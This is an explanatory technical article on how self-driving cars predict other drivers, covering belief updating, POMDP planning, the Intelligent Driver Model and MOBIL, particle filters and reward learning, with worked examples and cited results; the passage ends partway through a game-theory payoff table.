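# How self-driving cars learn models of other drivers, and what happens when the models are wrong

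## The control problem when other drivers' intentions are hidden

A self-driving car senses the road with cameras, radar and laser rangefinders, and a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. Driving on an empty road is mostly a geometry problem. In traffic, whether a gap is safe to enter often also depends on what the driver of the next car will do in the coming few seconds, which no sensor measures. Engineers therefore give the car a *driver model*, which is any rule, formula or network that predicts what another driver will do next, and the car uses those predictions to plan its own motion. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) classifies 200 of these models.

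A right turn on red is one of the simplest cases in which the driver model matters. The self-driving car, which engineers call the *ego vehicle*, may turn once there is a gap in the traffic it must yield to. If one car is approaching and its driver is going to slow down, the ego vehicle can turn now. Otherwise, it should wait.

*Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015) simulates this turn twice. In both runs, the ego vehicle had to have at least an 80% probability, at every moment, of being at least 0.4 (in the simulation's units) from the other car. In the first run, the software treated the other car's speed as exactly known, and the ego vehicle turned ahead of it. In the second, the software modeled the speed as a bell curve around the measured value, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the ego vehicle let the other car pass first.

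An error in speed grows into an error in position, so a standard deviation of 0.4 in speed becomes 0.8 in position after two seconds, which is as far ahead as the simulated car planned. To be 80% sure of its clearance, the car has to add 0.84 of the standard deviation in position, or about 0.67, to the original gap of 0.4. This more than doubles the required gap, to about 1.07.

The unknown in this model, though, is the other car's speed, not its driver's willingness to yield. The model assumes that the other car holds its speed, apart from some noise, whatever the ego vehicle does, so it treats a driver who would brake the same as one who would not. More recent planners include the driver's disposition among the unknowns.

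### From sensing to control

The software runs a loop, usually many times a second. Sensing turns camera, radar and laser signals into a list of nearby road users, with a position, speed and heading for each. Prediction uses that list and its recent history to produce one or more possible future paths for every road user, ideally with a probability for each path. The *planner* uses the predicted paths to choose the ego vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car moves, the other drivers respond, and the sensors detect the result in the next cycle.

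Brown and colleagues further divide the prediction stage into three tasks. The first is to estimate a driver's intention, such as a lane change in the next few seconds. The second is to estimate traits, including skill and style as well as fatigue and distraction. The third is to forecast the motion itself, which many systems do without estimating any intention.

Each stage cannot recover information that the previous one left out. A planner that receives only one predicted path per car cannot tell whether that path is nearly certain or a guess. The ego vehicle in Sadigh and Kapoor's first run is in roughly this position.

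### Hidden states and beliefs

A *hidden state* is a property of a driver that sensors cannot measure, such as aggressiveness or an intention to turn. Brown and colleagues also include the driver's mental picture of the traffic, which matters because a driver who has not noticed the ego vehicle can behave just like an aggressive one.

In place of the hidden state itself, the ego vehicle keeps a *belief*: a probability for each possible hidden state. Every movement by the other driver shifts the belief according to Bayes' rule, which Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, puts in one line:

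b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(u | x, θ)

Here θ is the hidden state, b is the old belief, b′ is the new belief, u is the action the other driver took, and x is the situation, including what the ego vehicle was doing. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to one. Hidden states that made the action likely gain probability, and the rest lose it.

*Interact, Instruct to Improve* (2025) reduces the hidden state to two values, yielding or rushing. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the self-driving car starts out 50% confident that the other driver is yielding. Its driver model gives a yielding driver a 60% chance of slowing down at any given moment, and a rushing driver a 20% chance. If the other car slows down, the belief that its driver is yielding rises to 75%, and a second slowdown raises it to 90%.

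If the driver then changes plan and stops slowing, each moment of steady speed halves the odds of yielding, so it takes four such moments to bring the belief below 50% again. Brown and colleagues note that step-by-step updating retains useful information from the distant past but is slow to discard it when behaviour suddenly changes.

A worse problem is that the 60% and the 20% both come from the driver model, which may be wrong. If rushing drivers at this junction also slow down 60% of the time, perhaps because the road bends, then the two slowdowns give no information about the driver's intention. The belief should have stayed at 50%, but the formula, using the model's 20%, would still return 90%.

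Researchers represent a self-driving car's beliefs about other drivers in several forms. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) uses a list of probabilities, one per intent. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses up to 1,000 weighted guesses for each car, each a complete set of driver traits.

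### Planning with a belief

Researchers usually model the ego vehicle's task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) attributes the partial observability to the unknown styles and intentions of the surrounding drivers. A POMDP consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, the observations each state produces, and a reward. In the freeway version by Sunberg and colleagues, the state includes every driver's traits, but the ego vehicle observes only positions and velocities. The reward counts time spent in the target lane and subtracts a penalty whenever any car brakes hard.

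A solution to a POMDP is a policy, a rule that picks an action for every belief to maximise the average total reward. Such a policy can favour an action because of what the car would learn from it. For example, creeping forward half a metre may be worth the time if the other driver's response makes clear who will go first.

Sunberg and colleagues measured how much the hidden states matter in a simulated move from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway. They compared a planner that assumed every driver was average with one that was given each driver's true traits. At the same rate of hard braking, once every two trips, the planner with the true traits reached the leftmost lane in half the time, saving 9 seconds. When traits varied independently of one another, a planner that used its whole belief about them recovered about half of this advantage, while one that treated its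 most likely guess as true did little better than the planner that assumed average drivers. When one trait, such as preferred speed, revealed all the others, both matched the planner that had the true traits. The simulation made crashes impossible, so these 2017 results concern time and comfort.

Problems of this size can't be solved exactly, so planners approximate. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) gives the ego vehicle nine manoeuvres to choose from (three reference paths, each with a sideways offset of −1, 0 or +1 metre) and plans 8 seconds ahead. It takes its belief about the other road users from a neural network that predicts several possible trajectories.

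*Model predictive control* also recurs throughout the field. At each step the planner computes a sequence of actions up to some horizon, carries out only the first, and starts again with fresh measurements. Replanning corrects for much of the prediction error, provided the error becomes apparent while the car still has room to brake. In a real car, replanning also has to be fast. Sadigh and Kapoor's simulated car could replan every 0.1 seconds, even though each plan took up to 2 seconds to compute, because the simulation could wait for the result.

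### Collisions and frozen robots

A planner that relies too heavily on its driver model will sooner or later pull out in front of someone who does not yield. The opposite failure is called the *frozen robot problem*, a term from work on robots in pedestrian crowds. The further ahead the planner predicts, the less certain it is about where each person will be, until the possible positions cover every path and it finds no safe way forward. The robot then stops or makes pointless detours.

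*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that more accurate predictions are not enough. Even if a robot knows every person's path exactly, it has to go around people walking shoulder to shoulder, because the prediction doesn't allow for them stepping aside. In 488 runs in a university dining hall, a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that had one. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

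The problem also occurs outside dense crowds. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) describes a self-driving car creeping across an intersection as a milder case, and argues that overcautious and overaggressive plans can both come from misjudging how willing people are to make room. The paper supports this with a worked example of one robot and one pedestrian at a door, which illustrates the idea more than it tests it. But the argument is consistent with Dragan's 2017 report that self-driving cars that treated people as moving obstacles never got to merge, or got stuck at four-way stops. Overly passive driving was still a concern in December 2025, when a reporter interviewed on KRWG (2025) said that the robotaxi company Waymo had deliberately made its cars "more confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic.

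Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) measured both failures in *When to Probe and When to Act*. They simulated merges and crossings with one other driver, who ranged from cooperative to aggressive, and varied the sensor noise and initial uncertainty across 2,880 runs.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Takes its best guess about the driver as true | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Keeps a fixed safety margin | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
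| Probes for information, without an adaptive margin | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Probes, with a margin that adapts to the belief | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

The adaptive planner provides most of the fixed margin's safety with much less delay. It is not the safest of the four, but the difference between its 0.9% collision rate and the safest planner's 0.5% is about a dozen collisions at most.

Its margin has a fixed part and a part proportional to the variance of the belief about the other driver. At one simulated crossing, the belief was at first spread almost evenly over cooperative, neutral and aggressive drivers, so the required margin was large. The ego vehicle edged forward, and by 1.3 seconds the belief had moved towards aggressive. As the belief became more certain, the variance-dependent part of the margin shrank, and the ego vehicle was clear of the junction at 5.5 seconds.

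Wang and colleagues compute the variance with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements. The filter lowers the variance according to how informative each measurement should be under the model, and how badly the measurement fits has little effect. The margin could therefore shrink about as fast for a driver unlike any the model allows for as for one who matches it well. The paper's performance analysis excludes this case by assuming that the variance reflects the true error and that the driver's character stays fixed during the encounter.

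### A model of others and a model of itself

The ego vehicle has a second model, the *self-model*, which predicts how the car will move in response to its controls. Dragan similarly distinguishes the theory of physics that robots already have from the theory of mind they will need around people. Both models are simplifications. Sadigh and Kapoor treated the car as a point mass, and Sunberg and colleagues let it change its sideways speed instantly, which no real car can do.

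Errors in the car's model of itself are easier to handle because engineers can measure them. They can take the car to a test track, command a swerve, and measure how far it strays from the plan, then repeat the test with worn tyres or on a wet surface. The tests give a tracking error bound, which is the farthest the car can stray under stated conditions, and the planner can leave that much extra room.

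Nobody can command other drivers to swerve in this way. Drivers differ from one another, change their minds halfway through a manoeuvre, and react to the self-driving car, so its own choices change the behaviour it is trying to predict. A bound that covers every driver has to be very wide. For example, a car approaching at 10 m/s will cover 12 metres in the next two seconds if its driver brakes at 4 m/s², and 24 metres if the driver accelerates at 2 m/s². Both are ordinary behaviour at a junction. A planner that keeps clear of the whole 12-metre range for every car in view is likely to freeze.

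The ego vehicle needs a driver model that covers a narrower range of behavior than what is physically possible, but drivers do not state the rules they follow. The model is *implicit* when software infers it from observed movement and stores it as fitted parameters, a fitted reward or the weights of a network. For example, Sunberg and colleagues estimated an aggressiveness score for each simulated car, within a traffic rule they had written beforehand. Dragan's cars used a reward function learned offline from human driving. In *Vec-QMDP*, the assumptions about other drivers are stored in the weights of the trajectory predictor.

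Brown and colleagues define a driver model as a collection of assumptions that are "not necessarily explicit", a definition that covers even the simplest methods. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, still lists constant velocity among the current ways to predict moving obstacles, alongside learned predictors and models of how others react. Predicting constant velocity means assuming that nobody will brake for the ego vehicle. An engineer can see that assumption in the formula and object to it. When the assumption is buried in network weights, it comes to light only when drivers behave differently from the prediction.

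## Estimating a driver's traits from rule-based traffic models

Traffic researchers wrote driver models before self-driving cars needed them. Many of these models are short formulas with a few parameters, such as the driver's preferred speed or following distance. A self-driving car can treat those parameters as another driver's hidden state and estimate the values that best explain how that driver's car moves. Sunberg and colleagues did this in their freeway study, using one formula for speed and another for lane changes.

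### The Intelligent Driver Model

The *Intelligent Driver Model*, or IDM, gives the acceleration or braking of a driver who is following another car. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to study how jams form on German freeways. The inputs are the car's speed v, the bumper-to-bumper gap g to the car in front, and the closing speed Δv, which is the car's own speed minus the speed of the car in front. The acceleration is

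a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g*/g)²]

where g* is the gap the driver would like to have:

g* = g₀ + Tv + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Sunberg and colleagues used these values for the parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Desired speed on an empty road | 27.8 m/s | 33.3 m/s | 38.9 m/s |
| T | Desired time gap to the car in front | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| g₀ | Gap when standing in a queue | 4 m | 2 m | 0 m |
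| a | Acceleration from standstill on an empty road | 0.8 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

Most of the parameter values come from *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008). A few were adjusted so that the normal driver's values are exactly halfway between the extremes.

Inside the square brackets, the 1 stands for full acceleration and the other two terms reduce it. The term (v/v₀)^δ rises to 1 as the car reaches its desired speed, so on an empty road the acceleration falls to zero at that speed. The exponent δ controls how late the acceleration falls. With δ = 1 the driver eases off steadily from the start, while with a very large δ the driver accelerates fully right up to v₀. Treiber and colleagues used δ = 4, and later studies usually keep that value.

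The term (g*/g)² produces the braking. It is small when the real gap is much longer than the desired one, and it grows quickly as the gap closes.

The last term of g* matters when the car is catching up with the one in front. Suppose a driver whose comfortable braking is 2 m/s² approaches a stationary car at 20 m/s. At 200 metres, steady braking of 1 m/s² would be enough to stop in time, and this term produces braking of 0.5 m/s². At 50 metres, the car needs 4 m/s², and the term produces 8 m/s². The modelled driver brakes gently while there is room and harder than necessary in an emergency, and Treiber and colleagues show that this keeps the model free of collisions.

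Unlike real drivers, who sometimes hit the car in front, an IDM driver responds instantly and is never distracted. Kesting and colleagues point out that a traffic safety model would have to describe human perception and reaction "with all its weak points", and that any collisions in models like the IDM have no predictive power.

The original evidence for the IDM also concerned traffic as a whole. Treiber and colleagues simulated identical cars and reproduced the different kinds of jam in their data by changing only the time gap T from one stretch of road to another. If a model in which everyone drives alike can roughly reproduce jams, doing so is weak evidence that the model can forecast a particular driver.

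### The MOBIL rule for lane changes

The IDM never leaves its lane. For lane changes, Sunberg and colleagues added MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane change". MOBIL uses the IDM to calculate accelerations with and without the lane change, and then applies two tests. The first is for safety:

ã_n ≥ −b_safe

Here n is the car that would end up behind the driver in the new lane, and the tilde marks an acceleration after the change. The driver stays put if that car would have to brake harder than b_safe. The other test is whether the change is worthwhile:

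(ã_c − a_c) + p × [(ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o)] > Δa_th

Here c is the driver's own car, and o is the car behind it in the old lane. The politeness factor p, between 0 and 1, is the weight the driver gives to other drivers' gains and losses. The threshold Δa_th rules out lane changes for trivial gains.

For example, suppose a lane change would gain the driver 0.5 m/s², make the new follower go from cruising to braking at 0.8 m/s², and let the old follower accelerate by an extra 0.1 m/s². The aggressive driver in the study has a politeness of 0 and a threshold of 0, so the total is 0.5 and the driver changes lanes. For the normal driver, with a politeness of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, the total is 0.15, which is just enough. The timid driver has a politeness of 1 and a threshold of 0.2. The total is −0.2, and the driver stays. (The safe braking limits are 3, 2 and 1 m/s², so all three pass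 the safety test.)

People also change lanes to reach an exit, and they may slow down beforehand to line up with a gap. MOBIL leaves out this kind of preparation, a choice that *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010) defends as keeping the model as simple as possible. A self-driving car that relies only on MOBIL may therefore misread other drivers. If someone cuts across two lanes to make an exit, the car's software has to attribute this to the driver's traits, such as low politeness.

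### Inferring the parameters with a particle filter

The two formulas together have eight parameters that vary between drivers, and Bayes' rule needs a probability for every combination of them. There are infinitely many. A *particle filter* approximates the belief with a finite set of weighted guesses, called particles, such as the 1,000 per car in the freeway study. Every 0.75 seconds, the ego vehicle updates them:

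1. It draws 1,000 new particles from the old ones, with probability proportional to their weights. Good guesses get copied and bad ones tend to disappear. It then changes a tenth of the new particles slightly at random, so that it does not run out of distinct guesses.
2. For each particle, it uses the IDM and MOBIL to simulate the other car 0.75 seconds ahead. It adds some random noise to the acceleration, because drivers do not follow a formula exactly.
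3. It compares each predicted speed with the speed the car actually reached, and gives the particle a weight of exp(−(observed − predicted)² / 2σ²). Here σ is the speed noise, 0.5 m/s.
4. If the particle put the car in the wrong lane, it multiplies the weight by 0.2.

Take a car doing 30 m/s, 40 metres behind another car at the same speed. If its driver is aggressive, the desired gap is 1.0 × 30 = 30 metres, and the acceleration is

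2.0 × [1 − (30/38.9)⁴ − (30/40)²] = 2.0 × [1 − 0.354 − 0.563] ≈ 0.17 m/s²

A timid driver would want a gap of 4 + 2.0 × 30 = 64 metres, and is already going faster than they would like:

0.8 × [1 − (30/27.8)⁴ − (64/40)²] = 0.8 × [1 − 1.356 − 2.56] ≈ −2.33 m/s²

After 0.75 seconds, the aggressive driver should be going about 30.1 m/s and the timid one about 28.3 m/s. If the ego vehicle measures the other car's speed as 29.9 m/s, the aggressive guess gets a weight of 0.90 and the timid guess 0.004, so a single measurement favours "aggressive" by about 200 to 1.

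This calculation leaves out the random noise in step 2. Including it scatters the predictions, which brings the average weights closer together and lowers the ratio to about 14 to 1. That is still strong evidence, but only for telling the two extremes apart. A normal driver would be travelling at 28.9 m/s, and the measurement favours aggressive over normal by only about 6 to 1 without the noise, or 2.5 to 1 with it.

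We also can't tell from the measurement which trait is responsible. A driver with a normal desired speed and normal acceleration, but with the aggressive driver's gaps, would reach 29.8 m/s, which is slightly closer to the measured speed than the prediction for a fully aggressive driver. Politeness has no effect on speed, so it can only be inferred from the driver's choice of lanes.

### How much the estimates help a planner

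A planner needs to know these traits because they determine how other drivers respond to it. Suppose the ego vehicle moves into a lane 25 metres ahead of another car, with both doing 30 m/s. According to the IDM, an aggressive driver, who is used to short gaps, would brake at 1.6 m/s² and a timid one at 5.5 m/s². Sunberg and colleagues count anything above 4 m/s² as hard braking, so the lane change is acceptable only in front of the aggressive driver.

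In the four-lane freeway task, all their planners used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many sequences of actions and responses, concentrates on the promising ones, and then carries out the first action of the best sequence. At each step the car could slow down, speed up or hold its speed while moving left, moving right or staying in its lane, or it could brake for the car ahead. The planners differed in what they assumed about other drivers:

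- The baseline planner assumed that everyone had the normal values.
- The most-likely planner ran the particle filter and treated the particle with the highest weight as the truth.
- The belief planner drew different particles for different simulations, so that its search covered many possible drivers. It also allowed for learning more about them later.
- The all-knowing planner had everyone's true traits. No real car could have these, so its results are an approximate upper bound.

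When traits were independent, the all-knowing planner took half as long as the baseline. It could also use its advantage to make trips more comfortable. At an average time of 10 seconds, it caused 0.4 fewer hard brakes per trip than the baseline, also a 50% reduction. Some of the belief planner's lead over the most-likely planner may have come from extra computation, since it ran 2,500 simulations per decision and the other planners ran 500.

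Both planners that estimated traits did far better when the traits were correlated. The simulated cars spent most of their time near their desired speed, which made that speed easy to estimate. But watching a car cruise provides little evidence of how its driver would react to someone cutting in, which the planner needs to predict. If fast drivers also keep short gaps and brake late, the planner can infer those traits from the desired speed. If the traits are independent, the planner has to act under uncertainty however long it watches the car cruise.

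Sunberg and colleagues call perfect correlation between a driver's traits "rather unrealistic". But with a correlation of 0.75, a filter that estimated only one aggressiveness score per driver still recovered most of what the baseline lost. They say that how strongly these traits are correlated in real drivers needs detailed study.

The simulation was designed to prevent crashes, so the study measures only efficiency and hard braking. IDM and MOBIL drivers do not crash, and the software reduced the random noise whenever it would have caused a collision. It also removed any action that would leave the ego vehicle unable to stop if the car ahead braked as hard as physically possible. The authors argue that a real car would probably have a separate crash-prevention system underneath the planner, and that drivers' behaviour just before a crash is hard to model. As a further simplification, the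 simulated drivers followed the same formulas that the filter used, so there was always a correct answer for the filter to find.

In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) gave the ego vehicle only 1,000 metres to make the three lane changes. They counted a run as unsafe if any car braked hard or fell below 15 m/s, and they gave every planner the same number of simulations. They also tested a pessimistic baseline, which modelled each driver's traits as redrawn at random at every step and so planned as if they could not be learned. It could be very safe, but it reached the target lane in at most 80% of runs. The planner that assumed all drivers were normal often reached the lane but caused many unsafe situations. Compared with these two, planning over the whole belief about drivers' traits typically either halved the rate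 of unsafe situations or increased the success rate by half.

A method called QMDP, which needs less computation, did almost as well in most cases. It averages over the belief about drivers' traits but assumes it will know every driver's true traits after the next step, so it never chooses an action in order to learn. This made little difference here because the car did not have to sacrifice performance to gather information. The full belief planner had a clear advantage over QMDP only when the traits were uncorrelated or nearly so.

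In a few cases, increasing the penalty for unsafe events led to more unsafe runs for planners with poor models of the other drivers, although the number of hard brakes per kilometre fell. Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute the extra unsafe runs to a more cautious car taking longer to reach its lane, which leaves more time for events it cannot predict.

The researchers also gave the planners the wrong range of traits. Performance fell substantially when the simulated drivers varied up to twice as widely as the planner assumed, but barely fell when they varied less than assumed. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a wider range of drivers than one expects to meet. But even the unexpected drivers in this test followed the IDM and MOBIL, and the researchers consider these driver models the main weakness of the study.

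Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, applied the same approach to merging onto a freeway. They used a version of the IDM with one extra parameter, a cooperation level c between 0 and 1. A driver on the freeway makes room for the merging car if

merging car's time to the merge point < c × driver's own time to the merge point

If the merging car is 4 seconds away and the driver is 5 seconds away, the driver makes room when c is above 0.8. If the ego vehicle sees the driver make room, it can therefore infer only that c is between 0.8 and 1.

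When the other driver was uncooperative, a planner that assumed full cooperation had a hard-braking incident in 65.2% of 250 trials. A planner that estimated c had none, but neither did one that always assumed no cooperation. With cooperative drivers, the latter even merged sooner, because it sped up to get in front. The encounter was designed to create a conflict, which suited this strategy. I would not expect always assuming no cooperation to work so well in dense traffic, but the experiment shows the danger of wrongly assuming cooperation much more clearly than the value of estimating c.

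### Tests on recorded traffic

Real drivers do not follow the IDM, so the next question is how well it predicts them once a filter has fitted it. Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues (2020), in *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction*, tested this on recordings from US Highway 101 and from German highways. For each car, their particle filter estimated two parameters: the desired speed, and how randomly the driver departs from the formula. The other parameters stayed at standard values. This table gives the typical position error (root mean square) after 5 seconds:

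| Prediction method | US 101 | German highways |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, parameters estimated for each driver | 5.9 m | 8.0 m |
| IDM, one set of parameters fitted to earlier data | 7.3 m | 35.1 m |
| IDM, standard parameters | 27.8 m | 18.3 m |
| Neural network trained to imitate drivers | 10.4 m | 13.6 m |
| Constant speed | 6.2 m | 2.4 m |

Estimating the parameters for each driver gives much more accurate predictions than using the standard values. But assuming that every car keeps its current speed is almost as accurate on the American road and more than three times as accurate on the German ones, where traffic flowed more freely. The authors suspect that using fixed values for drivers' preferred gaps made the IDM less accurate. The paper describes no separation between the driving used for estimation and the driving being predicted, so the IDM's measured accuracy may partly reflect its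 fit to the same data.

Cars predicted to hold a constant speed never react to anyone, a drawback that this comparison can't show. In the simulations of dense American traffic, the constant-speed assumption produced 113 collisions per scenario on average, and the IDM produced none. For planning, a model that reacts can be worth a somewhat larger error on undisturbed traffic. It is hard to judge from recordings how much extra error is acceptable, because they contain only how drivers responded to what actually happened.

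The filter was also slow, taking 30 seconds on a desktop processor to process 5 seconds of driving by 20 cars. In *Predicting Parameters for Modeling Traffic Participants*, Moradipari, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a faster method that estimates a driver's parameters from those of similar drivers. They first fitted the IDM to 1,992 cars on US 101, using each car's full recorded path. For a new car, they took one second of driving (10 video frames) and summarised it by the car's speed, its position within the lane and its distance behind the car ahead. They found the eight most similar cars in the collection and averaged their parameters, which took about a millisecond.

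On 1,484 other cars, the average error over the next 10 seconds was 4.8 metres, compared with 5.9 metres when every driver was given the same average parameters and 7.9 metres when cars were assumed to keep a constant speed. Two frames were enough to reduce the error to 5.3 metres, and going from 10 frames to 20 made no difference.

An oracle that chose each car's IDM parameters using the car's whole future path still had an average error of 4.4 metres. Better estimation could therefore reduce the error by at most about 0.4 metres compared with the borrowed parameters. Most of the remaining error comes from the model itself, including its assumption that nobody changes lanes. The model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the real driver. A filter can't fix this because it can only find the setting that fits best.

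### Combining rules with learned parameters

One response is to keep the rules but learn more of their parameters. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues, 2021) extended the earlier filter to merging, with the cooperation level among its parameters. On recordings of 87 cars, the fitted model followed the real paths more closely than the other versions of the IDM and caused no collisions. Setting everyone's cooperation to 1 also prevented collisions, but it brought the simulated traffic almost to a standstill. When 21 people watched videos of real and simulated merging, they told the two apart only about 56% of the time. This suggests the model is promising for simulating realistic traffic, but a self-driving car has the harder task of predicting the particular driver next to it.

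In *A Gray Box Model for Characterizing Driver Behavior*, Jung, Senanayake and Kochenderfer (2022) also learned parameters of MOBIL, and replaced its yes-or-no rule with a probability of changing lanes. They compared the particle filter with *expectation-maximization*, a method that alternates between estimating the hidden traits and refitting their distribution. Both methods cut the average error over 5 seconds from 4.2 metres with standard parameters to about 1.6 metres or less. With only 10 data points per car, neither was much better than the standard parameters. Moradipari and colleagues needed at most 10 data points from each new car because they already had the parameters of nearly 2,000 others.

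The learned versions were more realistic, but both produced a few collisions in these simulations, while the standard IDM and MOBIL produced none. Jung and colleagues attribute the collisions to the randomness in the learned models. The IDM avoids collisions because of its exact formula, so a modified version may not avoid them.

All these methods treat a driver's traits as fixed during the encounter, but Kesting and colleagues describe how drivers leave longer gaps after some time in a jam. In their model, the time gap can grow by a factor of up to 1.8, adjusting over about five minutes. A change this slow hardly matters during a merge that lasts a few seconds. A driver who looks down at a phone changes much faster, and a filter with little remaining uncertainty in its estimate will take time to update it.

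Chen, Ji and colleagues, in *Combining Model-Based Controllers and Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Traffic Simulation* (2022), used a neural network to continually update the IDM and steering parameters based on the surrounding traffic. The formulas then convert these parameters into acceleration and steering. In simulations based on the German recordings, 2.3% of the hybrid model's cars collided, compared with 4.9% for a purely neural model and 1.3% for the IDM with standard parameters. The purely neural cars were off the road 17.4% of the time, and the hybrid cars never were. The hybrid's speeds matched those of real drivers better than the standard IDM's did, so this hybrid, too, was more realistic but somewhat less safe.

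Some planners from 2025 and 2026 omit most of these parameters. *Vec-QMDP* relies on a neural network's predictions instead. Wang and colleagues kept a single scale of aggressiveness, and *Interact, Instruct to Improve* kept only two intentions. With so few possibilities, a planner may need only a couple of seconds of observation to choose between them, but it is less able to describe a driver who fits none of them.

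## Inferring what a driver wants and how the driver will respond

The IDM and MOBIL cover following another car and changing lanes, but they don't predict how a driver will react if the ego vehicle does something else, such as straddling two lanes or creeping into a junction. For a more general approach, engineers assume that drivers want certain things, such as to get ahead without hitting anyone, and predict that they will take the path that best satisfies those wants. Engineers write the wants as a *reward*, a formula that scores every possible path. Software learns the reward from recorded driving using *inverse reinforcement learning*.

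### From recorded driving to a reward

The reward is usually a weighted sum of *features*, which are quantities a driver plausibly cares about:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a feature, added up along the path, and each w is its weight. Researchers choose the features by hand and the software learns the weights. The first five features in this table come from Sadigh's 2017 dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, and the last comes from *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019).

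| Feature | Measure |
|---|---|
| Road edges | exp(−c × d²), where d is the distance to the edge |
| Lane position | The same curve, with d as the distance to the middle of the lane |
| Speed | (v − v_max)², where v_max is the speed limit |
| Heading | How closely the car points along the road |
| Other cars | A bell-shaped bump around the other car, longer along its heading than across it |
| Smoothness | exp(a − a_max), which grows quickly once acceleration passes a limit, and the same for turning |

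Real drivers do not follow any such formula exactly. The *noisy-rational model* therefore makes paths with a higher reward exponentially more likely, without making the best one certain:

P(u | x) = exp(β × R(x, u)) / Σ exp(β × R(x, u′))

Here u is the driver's path, x is the situation, and the sum covers every path u′ the driver could have taken. The number β, called the *model confidence*, ranges from zero to infinity in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021). At zero the driver picks a path at random, and as β grows the driver picks the best path more reliably. For example, if making room for a merging car has a reward of 2 and holding speed a reward of 1, the driver makes room 50% of the time with β = 0, 73% with β = 1 and 95% with β = 3.

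The model's predictions depend only on the product of β and the reward, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves them unchanged. Researchers can therefore set β to 1 while learning the weights. They can then keep the weights fixed and estimate β for each driver, which indicates how well the reward fits that person.

The best weights are those that make the recorded driving most probable. As an invented example, suppose drivers care only about making progress and staying clear of other cars. At one kind of merge, holding speed gains one unit of progress and brings the driver one unit closer to the merging car, and 73% of recorded drivers make room. With β = 1, this means that closeness weighs 1 more than progress. At another kind of merge, holding speed gains two units of progress and brings the driver just as close, and only 27% make room. Together, the two percentages give a weight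 of 2 for progress and 3 for closeness. With recordings of only the first kind of merge, many pairs of weights would fit equally well but give different predictions for the second.

For real paths, the sum in the formula has infinitely many terms, so Sadigh used a method that approximates the reward around each recorded path with a quadratic, for which the sum can be calculated exactly. The method requires each recorded path to be better than small variations of it, but not the best path possible. The weights describe how one person drove in a simulator, among cars that followed preset routes.

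### Planning with the predicted response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, used a reward of this kind to choose the ego vehicle's path. For any plan u_E that the ego vehicle might follow, the planner finds the path that would give the other driver the highest reward:

u_D*(u_E) = the u_D that maximises R_D(u_E, u_D)

It then looks for the plan that works out best for the ego vehicle once the driver has responded:

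u_E* = the u_E that maximises R_E(u_E, u_D*(u_E))

The ego vehicle uses the driver's reward R_D only to predict what the driver will do. How the outcome feels to the driver does not affect which plan the vehicle chooses unless engineers also include it in the vehicle's own reward R_E.

Sadigh and colleagues illustrate the effect with a lane change. A planner that treats the other car as a moving obstacle predicts the same path for that car whatever the self-driving car does, so it merges behind. The best-response planner predicts that the other driver will brake, so it merges ahead.

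The planner cannot try every plan, so it starts from one and improves it in small steps. For this it needs to know how a small change in its plan would change the driver's response. At the driver's best response, no small adjustment raises R_D, so the derivative of R_D with respect to u_D is zero. It has to be zero again after the driver has adapted to the changed plan, which gives

∂u_D*/∂u_E = −[∂²R_D/∂u_D²]⁻¹ × ∂²R_D/∂u_D∂u_E

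The last factor is how much a change by the ego vehicle alters what the driver would gain by, say, braking a little harder. The factor in brackets is how sharply the driver's reward drops away from its peak, so a driver who strongly prefers one path will move less. Like most methods that work in small steps, this one can settle on a plan that is better than any similar plan but not the best overall.

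The model also assumes that the driver knows the self-driving car's plan for the next few moments. Sadigh argues that the car plans only a short time ahead, so people can guess the rest of a movement from its beginning. She accepts that the model would work badly with a hostile driver.

### Leaders and followers

Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player, the leader, commits to a move and the other, the follower, responds. In the planner above, the ego vehicle always leads, but real drivers may not accept the role of follower. The table below illustrates this for a merge, using invented rewards. Each cell gives the ego vehicle's reward and then the other driver's.

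| | Driver brakes | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle merges now | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
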